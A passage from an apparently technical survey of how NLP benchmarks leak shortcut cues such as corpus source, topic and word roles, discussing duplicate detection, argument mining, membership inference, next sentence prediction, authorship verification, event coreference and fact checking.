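The ByteDance result is nearly as striking as Quora's, since the more elaborate features came within a point of a neural network given the texts (86.45%). In SNLI the gain is small and has a different cause. Some hypothesis writers reused one sentence for many captions, and the more often a hypothesis recurs, the more likely it is to be labelled entailment, perhaps because vague sentences are easy to reuse and true of many scenes.

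Predictions from the three numbers were barely more accurate than the fixed answer on MSRP and the inference labels of SICK, and less accurate on MultiNLI. The leak therefore occurs in particular datasets, not in sentence comparison in general. MSRP and SICK each have fewer than 10,000 pairs, though, so a weak pattern in them would be hard to detect.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that reads only the text picks up the pattern. They trained a Siamese LSTM, a neural network that processes two sentences in the same way and then compares the results. They then paired every distinct question from the training set with itself, which produced 517,970 duplicate pairs. These should be easy to classify because the two questions in each pair are identical.

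The network classified about one in ten pairs of identical questions as non-duplicates (its accuracy was 89.46%), and it tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in the training set. Since both halves of each pair are identical, the difference in scores must come from something about the individual question, which should not affect the score. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the network with weights that counteract this pattern, its accuracy on the identical pairs rose to 92.62%, which suggests that the pattern caused some of the errors but not most of them.

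The network had no access to the counts, so it presumably learned them indirectly. A question that occurs only once in the training set is usually in a negative pair, and the network may have associated either the wording of these particular questions or their general style with the negative label. The test cannot distinguish these two explanations because all its questions came from the training set. Splitting the benchmark so that no question occurs in both the training and test sets would remove any gain in score from memorising particular questions, but not a gain from learning their style.

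The network is very simple by current standards, and larger models would no doubt recognise identical questions more reliably. But the 79.63% from the three numbers doesn't depend on which model is tested, so a similar score from a newer model trained on these pairs would still be weak evidence that it can recognise duplicates.

### Seventeen datasets of arguments

A model that has learned how one dataset was put together should do badly on another dataset for the same task. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, using the task of deciding whether a sentence is an argument. This task classifies single sentences rather than relations, but it is closely related to argumentative relation classification, because a system usually has to find the arguments in a text before it can determine which of them support or attack each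 other.

Feger and colleagues reviewed 52 papers with datasets and kept 17 datasets, which cover student essays, medical abstracts, presidential debates, company earnings calls, tweets and other material. They drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each dataset and used 60% of them for training. They tested three standard language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and a fourth, WRAP, which had extra training on tweets to help it recognise arguments across topics. They trained each model on one dataset at a time and then tested it on the test sets of all 17, which gave a 17 by 17 table of scores per model.

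When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best scores averaged a macro F1 of 0.79. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, which is roughly what random guessing achieves on balanced data.

The figure of 97% somewhat overstates the failure, because some of the datasets are hard even for models trained on them. The best score on one dataset, made from Wikipedia discussion pages, was 0.65, so even a model that transferred to it perfectly would count as falling short. A fairer comparison is with the best score on the same test set. Feger and colleagues report this for a second experiment, in which they trained the models on 16 datasets and tested them on the seventeenth. The best of the four models scored an average of 0.12 below the dataset's own benchmark score. The gap was 0.02 for the earnings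 calls but 0.39 for a dataset called AEC, whose labels depend on five cue words and phrases, such as "if" and "but".

Some models also transferred well to other datasets. A model trained on scientific texts about sustainable development reached 0.82 on medical abstracts, although the two datasets share some subject matter. WRAP exceeded 0.8 on a dataset of tweets after training on several quite different datasets, but its extra training had also used Twitter material.

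Poor transfer shows that the models learned something specific to their dataset, but not what it was. To narrow this down, Feger and colleagues removed function words ("the", "against", "because"), other very common words and punctuation from the sentences, which deleted about half the words. In one example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". A reader can still tell what such a sentence is about, but it contains few signs that anybody is arguing. If the models had relied on the structure of arguments, their scores should have fallen sharply.

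| Model | Trained on one dataset: before | After | Trained on 16 datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The averages hardly changed for the three standard models when they had trained on one dataset, but these scores were already close to guessing and could not have fallen much. The results within single datasets are more informative because those scores started high. The best score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87 on one set of medical abstracts, and from 0.79 to 0.78 on a dataset of mixed web texts about eight controversial topics. On AEC it fell from 0.96 to 0.59, as expected, because the labels there depend on the words that Feger and colleagues removed. The AEC result shows that the removal does destroy structural signals when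 a dataset depends on them, so most of the datasets evidently don't depend on them much.

Content words can predict the label because arguments and non-arguments in a dataset tend to be about different things. Feger and colleagues found that sentences from the 17 datasets were similar in length, grammar and readability, but the datasets' vocabularies shared only 7% to 36% of their words. Arguments and non-arguments also differed in vocabulary.

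Models trained on a single dataset more likely learned which subjects and words go with "argument" in that dataset than the corpus membership cue described in the previous section. All their training sentences carry the same source label, so recognising the dataset cannot help them separate arguments from other sentences. A source cue would be available only if the dataset had itself drawn the two from different places. Training on 16 datasets makes associations with subjects and words less useful, because they differ between datasets, and the scores did rise by 0.05 to 0.08. But the models also had 16 times as many training sentences, which may account for part of the gain.

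Feger and colleagues' second explanation for the poor transfer is that the datasets define an argument differently. Most definitions are based on claims, but some treat a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance on an issue. In one dataset, an argument is anything that users of a debating website filed under "for" or "against". Even a model that had learned one of these definitions perfectly, without shortcuts, would make mistakes under another.

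The errors fit this explanation. On average, the models mistook 44% of arguments for non-arguments but only 26% of non-arguments for arguments, as one might expect if each dataset's definition of an argument includes some kinds that others leave out. The experiments do not show how much of the loss is due to the definitions and how much to the content words, a general difficulty with cross-corpus tests.

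### Support and attack within one corpus

A benchmark of support and attack relations can rule out a corpus cue by taking its unrelated pairs from the same documents as its related ones. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, did this with the Argumentative Microtexts, about 290 short texts in which annotators had marked which statements support or attack each other. Cakar and Kristensson added a "neutral" label for pairs of statements from the same text that had no marked relation. The resulting pairs were about 40% support, 40% neutral and 20% attack.

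Under these conditions, the source can't separate neutral pairs from the others, and the topic mostly can't either, because a short text usually sticks to one issue. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 still reached a macro F1 of 0.81, and ModernBERT, a much smaller model with about 500 million parameters, reached 0.79. Models can therefore score well on this task without a corpus membership cue.

Some cues within a single statement could remain. For example, if a text's main claim takes part in more relations than its other statements do, a model could learn to avoid "neutral" whenever it recognises a main claim. Training and test pairs also came from the same collection, so the scores don't show whether the models would recognise support in a newspaper or a courtroom. Cakar and Kristensson cite the work of Feger and colleagues as a reason to prefer a large model for another part of their system,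 which extracts statements from a text. They argue that a model that large is unlikely merely to memorise a dataset's patterns. This is plausible, but a high score within one collection cannot confirm it.

### Tests of whether a text was in the training data

The clearest case of a corpus cue undermining a whole line of research is membership inference, where the relation is between a text and a model. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. People want to use these attacks to prove that a company trained on copyrighted books, or to check whether a test was already in the training data. The attacks typically measure how predictable the text is to the model, on the theory that text from the training data will be more predictable.

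To evaluate a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). The developers of large models rarely publish their training data or set aside a comparable sample, so researchers have often collected the two groups separately. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages about events from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the older pages. But the two groups also differ in what they are about, so a page that mentions 2023 can be identified as a non-member without access to the model.

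*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compares "blind" attacks with the best published attacks on eight datasets. The blind attacks use only the text, not the model. Some search the text for dates, and others use a bag-of-words classifier or a short list of telling words and phrases.

The comparison uses two measures. One is the share of members that an attack identifies when it mislabels only 1% or 5% of non-members as members. The other is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

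| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
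| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind attacks did at least as well on all eight. Some of the margins are too small to mean much, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild some of the datasets because the originals were not public. But even a tie is a problem, because an attack that examines the model should beat one that doesn't.

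Several of the datasets came from researchers who had tried to prevent this problem. In the Gutenberg dataset, both groups contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. However, the online library added the members before February 2019 and the non-members after it. In between, the library changed a link in the preface it adds to each book, so that the link ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without this formatting, a blind attack could use the text of the books to identify 16.6% of members at a 1% false alarm rate.

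In the image caption dataset, the members were original captions and the non-members were translations into English, chosen to be hard to tell from the members on average. Das and colleagues found that some of the original captions contained stray Russian letters and special spaces that the translation program would hardly ever produce. Each of these characters appeared in only a fraction of a percent of members, but an attack that needs to identify only a few texts with confidence can use them.

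A successful blind attack shows that the cue is in the data, but not that the published attacks use it. Attacks that rely on how improbable a model finds a text could plausibly do so unintentionally. A page about events in 2023 contains names and phrases that were not in the training data of a model trained in 2022, so the model will assign it a low probability whether or not similar pages were in that data. Such an attack would then separate old pages from new ones. Das and colleagues mention supporting evidence from earlier work, where the attacks improved as the time gap between members and non-members grew. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also concludes that such differences systematically inflate how much a model seems to have memorised, and proposes a statistical correction.

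Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had split the data into training and test sets at random, such as those trained on a large text collection called the Pile. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that some of these models used a version of the Pile in which the developers had removed repeated documents from the training set only. If two near-identical copies of a rare document land in the training set, one is removed, whereas both would stay in the test set. The two sets therefore differ slightly even though the original split was random.

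Another benchmark, MIMIR, removes test documents that overlap with the training set but leaves duplicates within the test set, so the two sets still differ. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of MIMIR's splits.

Wang and colleagues removed the corpus cue by using the order of training in the Pythia models, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of each model along the way. They took the copy from step 97,000, before the model had been through the data once, and used texts from before that step as members and texts from after it as non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups differ only by chance. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and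 none was significantly better than guessing.

Membership can still sometimes be detected. Wang and colleagues note that a method that needs much more computation, because it involves training many comparison models, has succeeded on language models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks had a modest ability to detect membership even after careful matching. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, and selected members and non-members that matched in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on these texts, while the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68. One of the simplest attacks, which takes into account how far a standard program can compress the text, scored 0.59 on texts from the main phase of training and 0.78 on those from a later phase. The later phase included curated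 mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other material.

Shi and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark in which members and non-members no longer matched. The models and attacks were the same, but the AUC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42, and none of the 15 attacks they tested this way was robust. This is direct evidence that the attacks' results depend on differences between collections as well as on membership. The change in AUC can be larger than the best attack's advantage over guessing on matched texts.

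Two collections can be distinguishable even if a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.50 on them. On C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel's bag-of-words classifier was right only 63.5% of the time, while a neural network reached 87.4%. Some of the 0.68 could therefore come from differences that word counts miss. This is less of a concern for Wang and colleagues, because they also ran blind classifiers on BERT representations and took both groups from one shuffled sequence.

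## When does a model recognise a shared topic instead of the relation?

A benchmark can take all its texts from one collection and still let a model succeed by recognising the topic. One example is next sentence prediction, one of BERT's two training tasks, in which the model reads two passages and decides whether the second directly follows the first. In half of the pairs it does, and in the other half the second passage comes from a different document, so the model can answer "next" whenever the passages share a topic. BERT's developers hoped the task would prepare the model for work such as natural language inference, but other researchers later found its effect unreliable and dropped the task.

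### Next sentences and swapped sentences

*ALBERT* (2019), which introduced a smaller relative of BERT, argues that next sentence prediction mixes recognising a shared topic with recognising that one passage continues the other, and that topic is easier to learn. The paper proposes sentence-order prediction instead. The positives are still two consecutive passages in the right order, but the negatives are the same two passages reversed. The passages share a topic under both labels, so topic no longer helps a model tell the labels apart.

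The researchers trained three versions of a small ALBERT model, with 12 million parameters, to fill in missing words. One version also learned next sentence prediction, and another learned sentence-order prediction. The researchers then tested each version on both sentence tasks, where guessing would score about 50%, and on five standard benchmarks for question answering, inference and sentiment.

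| Extra training task | Next sentence prediction | Sentence-order prediction | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next sentence prediction can't determine which of two passages from the same document comes first, even though it does very well on its own task. A model of this size can learn the order task, since the version trained on it reached 86.5%, but next sentence prediction evidently doesn't require learning about order.

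Training on order, by contrast, helped a good deal with next sentence prediction, although the model had never seen a pair of passages from different documents. The researchers presume it noticed broken links between the passages. For example, if the second passage begins with "She" and the first doesn't mention a woman, the passages may be in reverse order or from different documents. If both tasks had taught the same ability, each model should have done fairly well on the other's task.

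*ALBERT* shows that a model trained on next sentence prediction ignores the order of passages, since it scores about 50% on the order task. The paper concludes that the model learns only to detect a change of topic, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Two passages in reverse order are still neighbours, so a model that had learned to recognise neighbouring passages in either order would also score about 50%. The model very plausibly relies on topic, but this is an inference, because passages from one document also share names, style and layout. The training texts came from both books and Wikipedia, so some negative pairs may even have joined a novel to an encyclopedia article, which would add a corpus cue.

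Pairs of non-adjacent passages from the same document would help to separate these explanations. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used such pairs in training, though not to examine BERT, in *Improving Long Document Topic Segmentation Models With Enhanced Coherence Modeling*. They shuffled the topics within a document, replaced some with topics from other documents, and then shuffled the sentences within each topic. The model had to label each pair of adjacent sentences in the result as on different topics, on the same topic with the second originally following the first, or on the same topic but not originally in that sequence. It therefore had to recognise topic and order separately.

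Yu and colleagues wanted a model that divides long articles into topics, so they intended it to recognise topics. The extra task raised the F1 score of their main model from 82.2 to 83.1 on Wikipedia articles about cities, and from 72.3 to 73.7 on articles about diseases. These scores measure how well the model finds topic boundaries, not how much it learned about order.

Passages on the same topic also tend to repeat the same names. In *Zero-Shot Text Classification via Self-Supervised Tuning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to pick the first sentence of a paragraph from a list, given the rest of the paragraph. If the paragraph is about a former mayor called Berryman and only one candidate contains his name, the model can choose it by matching the name, without understanding either text. Liu and colleagues therefore added first sentences from other paragraphs of the same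 article, some of which also mention Berryman. For product reviews, they similarly took wrong candidates from the same product category but found no meaningful improvement, perhaps because reviews of two different kitchen gadgets have much less in common than two paragraphs about one man.

### Coherence without a change of topic

If models rely on topic, training them only on negatives that keep the topic the same may not be enough to fix the problem. Researchers who study coherence, the property that makes a text more than a list of sentences, had long trained models this way. They used a newspaper article as the coherent text and the same article with its sentences shuffled as the incoherent one.

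Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, tested whether models trained in this way could recognise other kinds of incoherence. In one test, a sentence that resembled the rest of the text but came from a different document replaced one of the original sentences. In another, the model had to choose between a plausible and an implausible ending to a short story. The model always had to give the better of two texts a higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

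| Model | Shuffled news articles | Intruder in news | Intruder in Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Coherence Discriminator (2019), best version | 90.4% | 61.2% | 55.1% | 51.8% |
| Unified Coherence model (2019) | 94.1% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| XLNet, same kind of training | 98.2% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| XLNet, more and harder negatives | 98.6% | 93.4% | 72.0% | 74.6% |

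The two older models recognised more than 90% of the shuffled articles but often did little better than guessing on the other tests. They can't have learned to rely on changes of topic, because the topic stayed the same within each training pair. They may have learned some other pattern in news articles, such as full names coming before surnames. Matching the topic therefore blocks one shortcut but doesn't ensure that a model learns everything that makes a text coherent.

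The training task only partly explained the failure. XLNet, a larger language model pretrained on a great deal of text, did much better on the intruders and endings after training on the same shuffled articles. Jwalapuram and colleagues then gave it five negatives per article instead of one and selected those that were hardest for the model, which brought smaller gains. They also cite earlier work by Pishdad and others, who retrained several coherence models to detect changes of topic and wrong connecting words. Pishdad and others also found that success on shuffled articles only partly predicts success on other tests.

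### Topic as a stand-in for the author

In authorship verification, a model can rely on topic instead of authorship in two ways. First, people often return to the same subjects, so two texts about one subject may be more likely to have the same author than two random texts, and a model can use the shared subject as evidence of a match. Second, a model can learn which particular words go with which label. If one prolific author wrote many of the training stories about wizards, the model may learn to predict "same author" whenever both texts mention wands and spells.

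Researchers often guard against topic shortcuts with a cross-topic split, which puts different topics in the training and test sets. What a model learned about wands should then be useless on a test pair about hospitals. The split doesn't control whether the two texts in a test pair share a topic, so it does more to stop a model from relying on topic words it learned in training than to stop it from using a shared topic as a cue.

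Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, argue that words learned in training can recur in the test set even when the data are split by topic. Topics with different labels can be similar. If "restaurants" is in the training set and "cooking" in the test set, the test topic is hardly unseen. They call this topic leakage. Their data are fan fiction, and each story's topic is the book, film or series it is based on. Random splits put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set, and separated *Star Wars* from *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*.

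Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a set of topics that are as dissimilar as possible before anyone splits the data. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The average of a topic's vectors represents the topic.
2. The selection starts with the topic that is least similar to all the others on average.
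3. For every remaining topic, the method measures the similarity to each topic selected so far and computes

leakage score = average similarity × highest similarity

4. It adds the topic with the lowest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has enough topics. It discards the rest.

The leakage score includes the highest similarity to catch near-duplicates. Suppose the method has already selected three topics. A candidate with similarities to them of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has an average of 0.5 and a leakage score of 0.25. A candidate with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same average but a score of 0.45, because it closely resembles one of the selected topics.

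Sawatphol and colleagues selected 70 topics with HITS and, for comparison, drew five random sets of 70 topics. They split each set into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The most similar pair of training and test topics had a similarity of 0.97 in the random sets, compared with 0.87 for HITS. They tested five methods, including one that they designed to depend on topic. This method hides the most frequent words, such as "the" and "are", and compares only the remaining words of the two texts. The scores below are averages of four performance measures, each with a maximum of 1.

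| Method | Random topics | Topics selected by HITS |
|---|---|---|
| Short letter sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Compression (how well one text predicts the other) | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR (neural network) | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Content words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2 (neural network) | 0.671 | 0.648 |

Only the compression and content-word methods had statistically significant drops. O2D2 dropped as much as the content-word method, but its scores varied so widely that its drop could be due to chance.

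Sawatphol and colleagues infer from the drop that the compression method relies partly on topic. This evidence is indirect, because the two columns use different test stories, which might also differ in difficulty for other reasons. The content-word method clearly relies on topic too, because it uses only content words. It still does surprisingly well on the dissimilar topics, possibly because it compares the two texts of a pair and can use their shared subject even if nothing like that subject occurred in training. Content words can also reveal an author's habits, such as a preference for "automobile" over "car". But since a method without any function words scores 0.852, a high score on this test can't by itself show that a model has learned an author's style apart from the subject.

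HITS also made the ranking of the methods more stable. Sawatphol and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across the ten test sets, where 1 means the order is always the same. Agreement averaged 0.92 for HITS and 0.86 for the random sets, where it ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In the random sets, the letter-sequence and compression methods often swapped first and second place, so the choice of topics could decide which method seemed best.

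It is less clear that HITS stabilised the ranking by reducing leakage. On random topics, the two leading methods were practically tied, so their order could easily change. Under HITS, compression fell behind, which made the order more consistent. Sawatphol and colleagues also tried other numbers of topics and found no clear link between stability and topic similarity. Similarity rose steadily from 50 to 90 topics, but agreement stayed between 0.88 and 0.93. With 100 topics, agreement dropped to 0.84. Agreement also depended on the vectors used to represent topics. With two older types of vector, it was 0.78 and 0.65, lower than with random topics.

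The method requires topic labels and a dataset large enough that much of it can be discarded. Sawatphol and colleagues tried to avoid discarding data by merging each unselected topic with its nearest selected neighbour, but the rankings were then slightly less stable. They released datasets with random topics and with dissimilar topics as a benchmark called RAVEN, and propose measuring a model's reliance on topic by how much its performance drops from the first to the second. A large, consistent drop suggests that the model relies on topic, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because both versions may contain pairs whose two texts share a subject.

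### Telling similar events apart

Event coreference resolution is the task of grouping expressions that refer to the same event. Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution*, give an example from ECB+, a standard dataset of news articles. Two articles report that Barack Obama may "name" Sanjay Gupta as Surgeon General and that his team has "approached" Gupta. Two others report that Obama "will name" Regina Benjamin to the same post. "Name" and "approached" refer to the same event in the Gupta articles, but "name" refers to a different event in the Benjamin articles.

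The makers of ECB+ deliberately made events harder to tell apart by topic. They started with a dataset in which each topic was a set of articles about one event, and added to each topic a second set about a different event of the same kind. Hsu and Horwood (2022), in *Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Document Coreference Resolution of Events and Entities*, point to a topic that combines riots in Brooklyn with riots in Greece, each after police had killed a teenager. A model can't tell these events apart by recognising that the articles are about riots.

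Several later systems avoided the difficulty by first sorting the articles into groups by vocabulary, then looking for matching events only within each group. The sorting was nearly perfect because each group consisted of very similar reports of one event, so the systems never had to compare a Brooklyn killing with a Greek one. Other researchers gave their systems the correct groups. *Streamlining Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (2020) also criticises this practice for removing the intended ambiguity, and adds that such groups can separate reports that belong together, since a few events occur in both halves of a topic.

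Cattan and colleagues measured how much the sorting helped their model. It scored an F1 of 71.1 when it worked on each group of reports separately, and 62.0 when it worked on both halves of a topic together. These scores average three measures of how well the model's groupings match the correct ones. On one of the three, precision fell by 16 points but recall by only 7, as one would expect if the model often merged two similar events.

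In these experiments the model was given the expressions that refer to events. When it had to find them itself, its score fell from 54.4 to 48.6. Cattan and colleagues report a much larger drop of about 33 points, but that figure combines the effects of making the model find the expressions, giving no credit for events mentioned only once, and removing the groups. Removing the groups accounted for only 4 to 9 points, depending on the other two settings.

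Hsu and Horwood also removed the topics, so that any event mention in the test set could match any other. The test set has 1,780 event mentions in 10 topics. If the topics were equally large, removing them would raise the number of possible pairs about tenfold, and nearly all the new pairs would be negatives. Their model's F1 score fell from 74.4 within topics to 65.2 on the whole test set. The score of a simple rule that matches any two expressions with the same basic form, such as "killed" and "killing", fell from 58.1 to 50.4.

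On one measure, the simple rule's recall stayed at 72.9% because it still found the same matches, but its precision fell from 72.4% to 60.5% because it now also matched killings in unrelated stories. The same rule had avoided these mistakes earlier only because of the topics in the data.

Hsu and Horwood trained their model only on pairs from within a topic, and chose positives with dissimilar wording and negatives with similar wording. The median similarity was 0.62 for the positive event pairs and 0.80 for the negatives, so a model that assumed similar articles were about the same event would usually have been wrong. This training probably helped with the Brooklyn and Greek riots. But it included no pairs of events from different topics, and on the whole test set the model's precision on one measure fell from 71.4% to 51.7%, while its recall hardly changed. The WikiQA models in an earlier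 section, also trained mainly on matched negatives, had the same problem.

The systems that sort articles first use topic in an explicit step of the program. The reason scores fall without that step can only be inferred. The loss of precision suggests that the models confuse similar events, but any imperfect model would produce more false matches from a larger set of candidates, whatever features it uses.

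### Evidence that has nothing to do with the claim

Fact checking has a similar problem with the label "not enough information". *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. Other people then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer is on the same topic as the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but does not refute it, because a person can have two nationalities. Under the guidelines, the claim therefore lacks enough information unless there is more explicit evidence.

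The dataset records the relevant sentences for supported and refuted claims but none for the third label, because the annotators found nothing that settled those claims. A classifier that compares claims with evidence needs some text for these too, so Thorne and colleagues supplied a sentence in two ways, taking it either from the Wikipedia page most similar to the claim or at random from all of Wikipedia. They then compared two classifiers, using the recorded evidence for the other two labels.

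| Classifier | Sentence from the nearest page | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 65.13% | 73.81% |
| Decomposable attention | 80.82% | 88.00% |

Accuracy was 7 to 9 points higher with random sentences, which Thorne and colleagues note were unrelated to the claims. A model can tell that a sentence about a railway station is unrelated to a claim about Shakira without checking any facts. One of the simple network's inputs measured the words shared by claim and evidence, which made this mismatch easy to detect. A third of the development claims lacked enough information, so if the whole gain came from them, accuracy within that group would be 22 to 26 points higher.

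These results don't show directly that the classifiers used topic, because Thorne and colleagues did not test one trained classifier on the same claims paired with random sentences and then with related ones. Sentences from the nearest page may be harder to judge for other reasons, and some might contain relevant information that the annotators missed.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) includes a more direct test on part of the same dataset. The researchers trained simple word-count classifiers with three kinds of evidence for this label: a placeholder instead of real evidence, near misses from a keyword search, and random sentences. They then tested each classifier on all three kinds. A perfect score is 1.

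| Evidence in training | Tested on placeholder | Tested on near misses | Tested on random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Near misses | 0.614 | 0.373 | 0.327 |
| Random sentences | 0.237 | 0.414 | 0.476 |

The classifier trained with the placeholder had learned to recognise only the placeholder. It identified the label perfectly when the placeholder was present and never when real sentences replaced it. Such evidence is rarely more direct, but the cue here is missing evidence rather than an unrelated topic.

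The effect of topic is much smaller in these results. The classifier trained on random sentences lost only 0.06 on near misses, and it did better on them than the classifier trained on near misses. This is probably because a classifier that only adds up the weights of the words in the claim and the evidence can't use a match between them as a cue, for the reason given in the section on building benchmarks. A classifier given the length of the texts and their overlap in words behaved more as expected. After training on near misses, it scored 0.536 on random sentences but 0.406 on near misses.

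*FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking dataset that also uses tables, doesn't need invented evidence. Its annotators had to record the most relevant information they could find, even when it did not settle the claim. A claim about Shakira therefore comes with text about Shakira, whichever of the three labels it has.

### Training with no negatives, random negatives and matched negatives

Most of these studies compare scores across different test sets, so part of each difference in score may come from the test sets. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, September 2026) reports an experiment that kept the test set the same and varied only the training.

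A common way to predict when a language model's answer is wrong is to ask the model the same question many times, 20 in this case, and check whether the answers agree. If it answers "Paris" every time, it is probably more reliable than if it alternates between "Paris" and "Madrid". The method needs an encoder, a program that turns each answer into a vector so that answers with the same meaning get similar vectors. The relation here is whether two answers state the same fact.

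Standard encoders are poor at recognising the relation between two texts because they respond mainly to the topic. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, as if replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in "The capital of France is Paris". Although the altered answers contradicted the originals, a standard encoder gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. These similarity scores show the encoder's reliance on topic and wording directly, so there is no need to infer it from a fall in score.

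They then trained an encoder on sets of three answers: a correct answer (the anchor), another correct answer to the same question (the positive) and a negative. The training reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, similarity to negative − similarity to positive + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the positive is at least 0.2 more similar to the anchor than the negative is, so unrelated negatives contribute little to training. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.95. If the negative answers a different question and has a similarity of 0.05, the expression comes to −0.70, so the loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing from the example. If the negative is a wrong answer to the same question, with a similarity of 0.91, the loss is 0.16. To reduce it, the encoder has to rely less on the shared words and more on the name of the city.

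Hoche and colleagues compared an untrained encoder with three trained ones. One was trained only on positive pairs, one with negatives from other questions, and one with incorrect answers to the same question. They tested all four with six language models, each on three sets of questions, some about images. The AUROC in the table is the same measure as the AUC above. Here it is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

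| Training of the encoder | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positive pairs only | 0.650 |
| None | 0.679 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Training without negatives made the encoder worse. Without negatives, an encoder can reduce its training loss by giving all texts similar vectors, which moves correct answers closer to wrong ones as well as to each other. Training with random negatives improved on the untrained encoder by 0.026, and training with same-question negatives improved on it by 0.080.

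Same-question negatives did better than random ones on all six sets of questions, by about 0.03 on three of them and by 0.12 on WebQuestions. Random negatives did worse than no negatives on WebQuestions, and slightly worse than no training on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs.

Hoche and colleagues' explanation for the advantage is that an encoder can separate answers to different questions by topic, but has to find the factual difference between two answers to the same question. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the AUROC measures how useful the encoder is for spotting errors, not which features it uses. The encoder trained on random negatives can't depend on topic alone, since it scored 0.705 on a test where all the answers it compares are about the same question. Some of the gain may also come from the same-question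 negatives being more like the test, since in both cases a language model produced the wrong answers to a single question.

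## Do models learn the relation between two words or names, or only what each one is like?

Passages, claims and arguments are long enough to have a recognisable style and topic. Other benchmarks use single words or names, which are too short to have a style but often have a typical role. For example, "animal" usually names a category, and a famous entrepreneur mentioned in a sentence about a founding is usually the founder. A model that has learned these roles can label many pairs correctly without considering how the two items are related.

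The typical role of a word or name, like a recognisable corpus, is a cue that a model can pick up from a single item. But the role belongs to the word or name itself, so this cue can still occur in a benchmark that takes all its pairs from one source and matches them by topic.

### How a classifier scores two word vectors

Researchers have studied this cue most closely for the kind-of relation. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) show that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. For example, people see a dog as a clearer case of an animal than a dinosaur or an amoeba. Most datasets, however, only allow a yes or no answer.

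Many systems of the 2010s made this decision with word vectors. A program records the contexts in which each word occurs in a large collection of text and condenses them into a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A classifier receives the vectors for x and y joined end to end, written [x; y]. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

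The weights fall into two halves, w₁ for the first word and w₂ for the second, so the total is:

w · [x; y] = w₁ · x + w₂ · y

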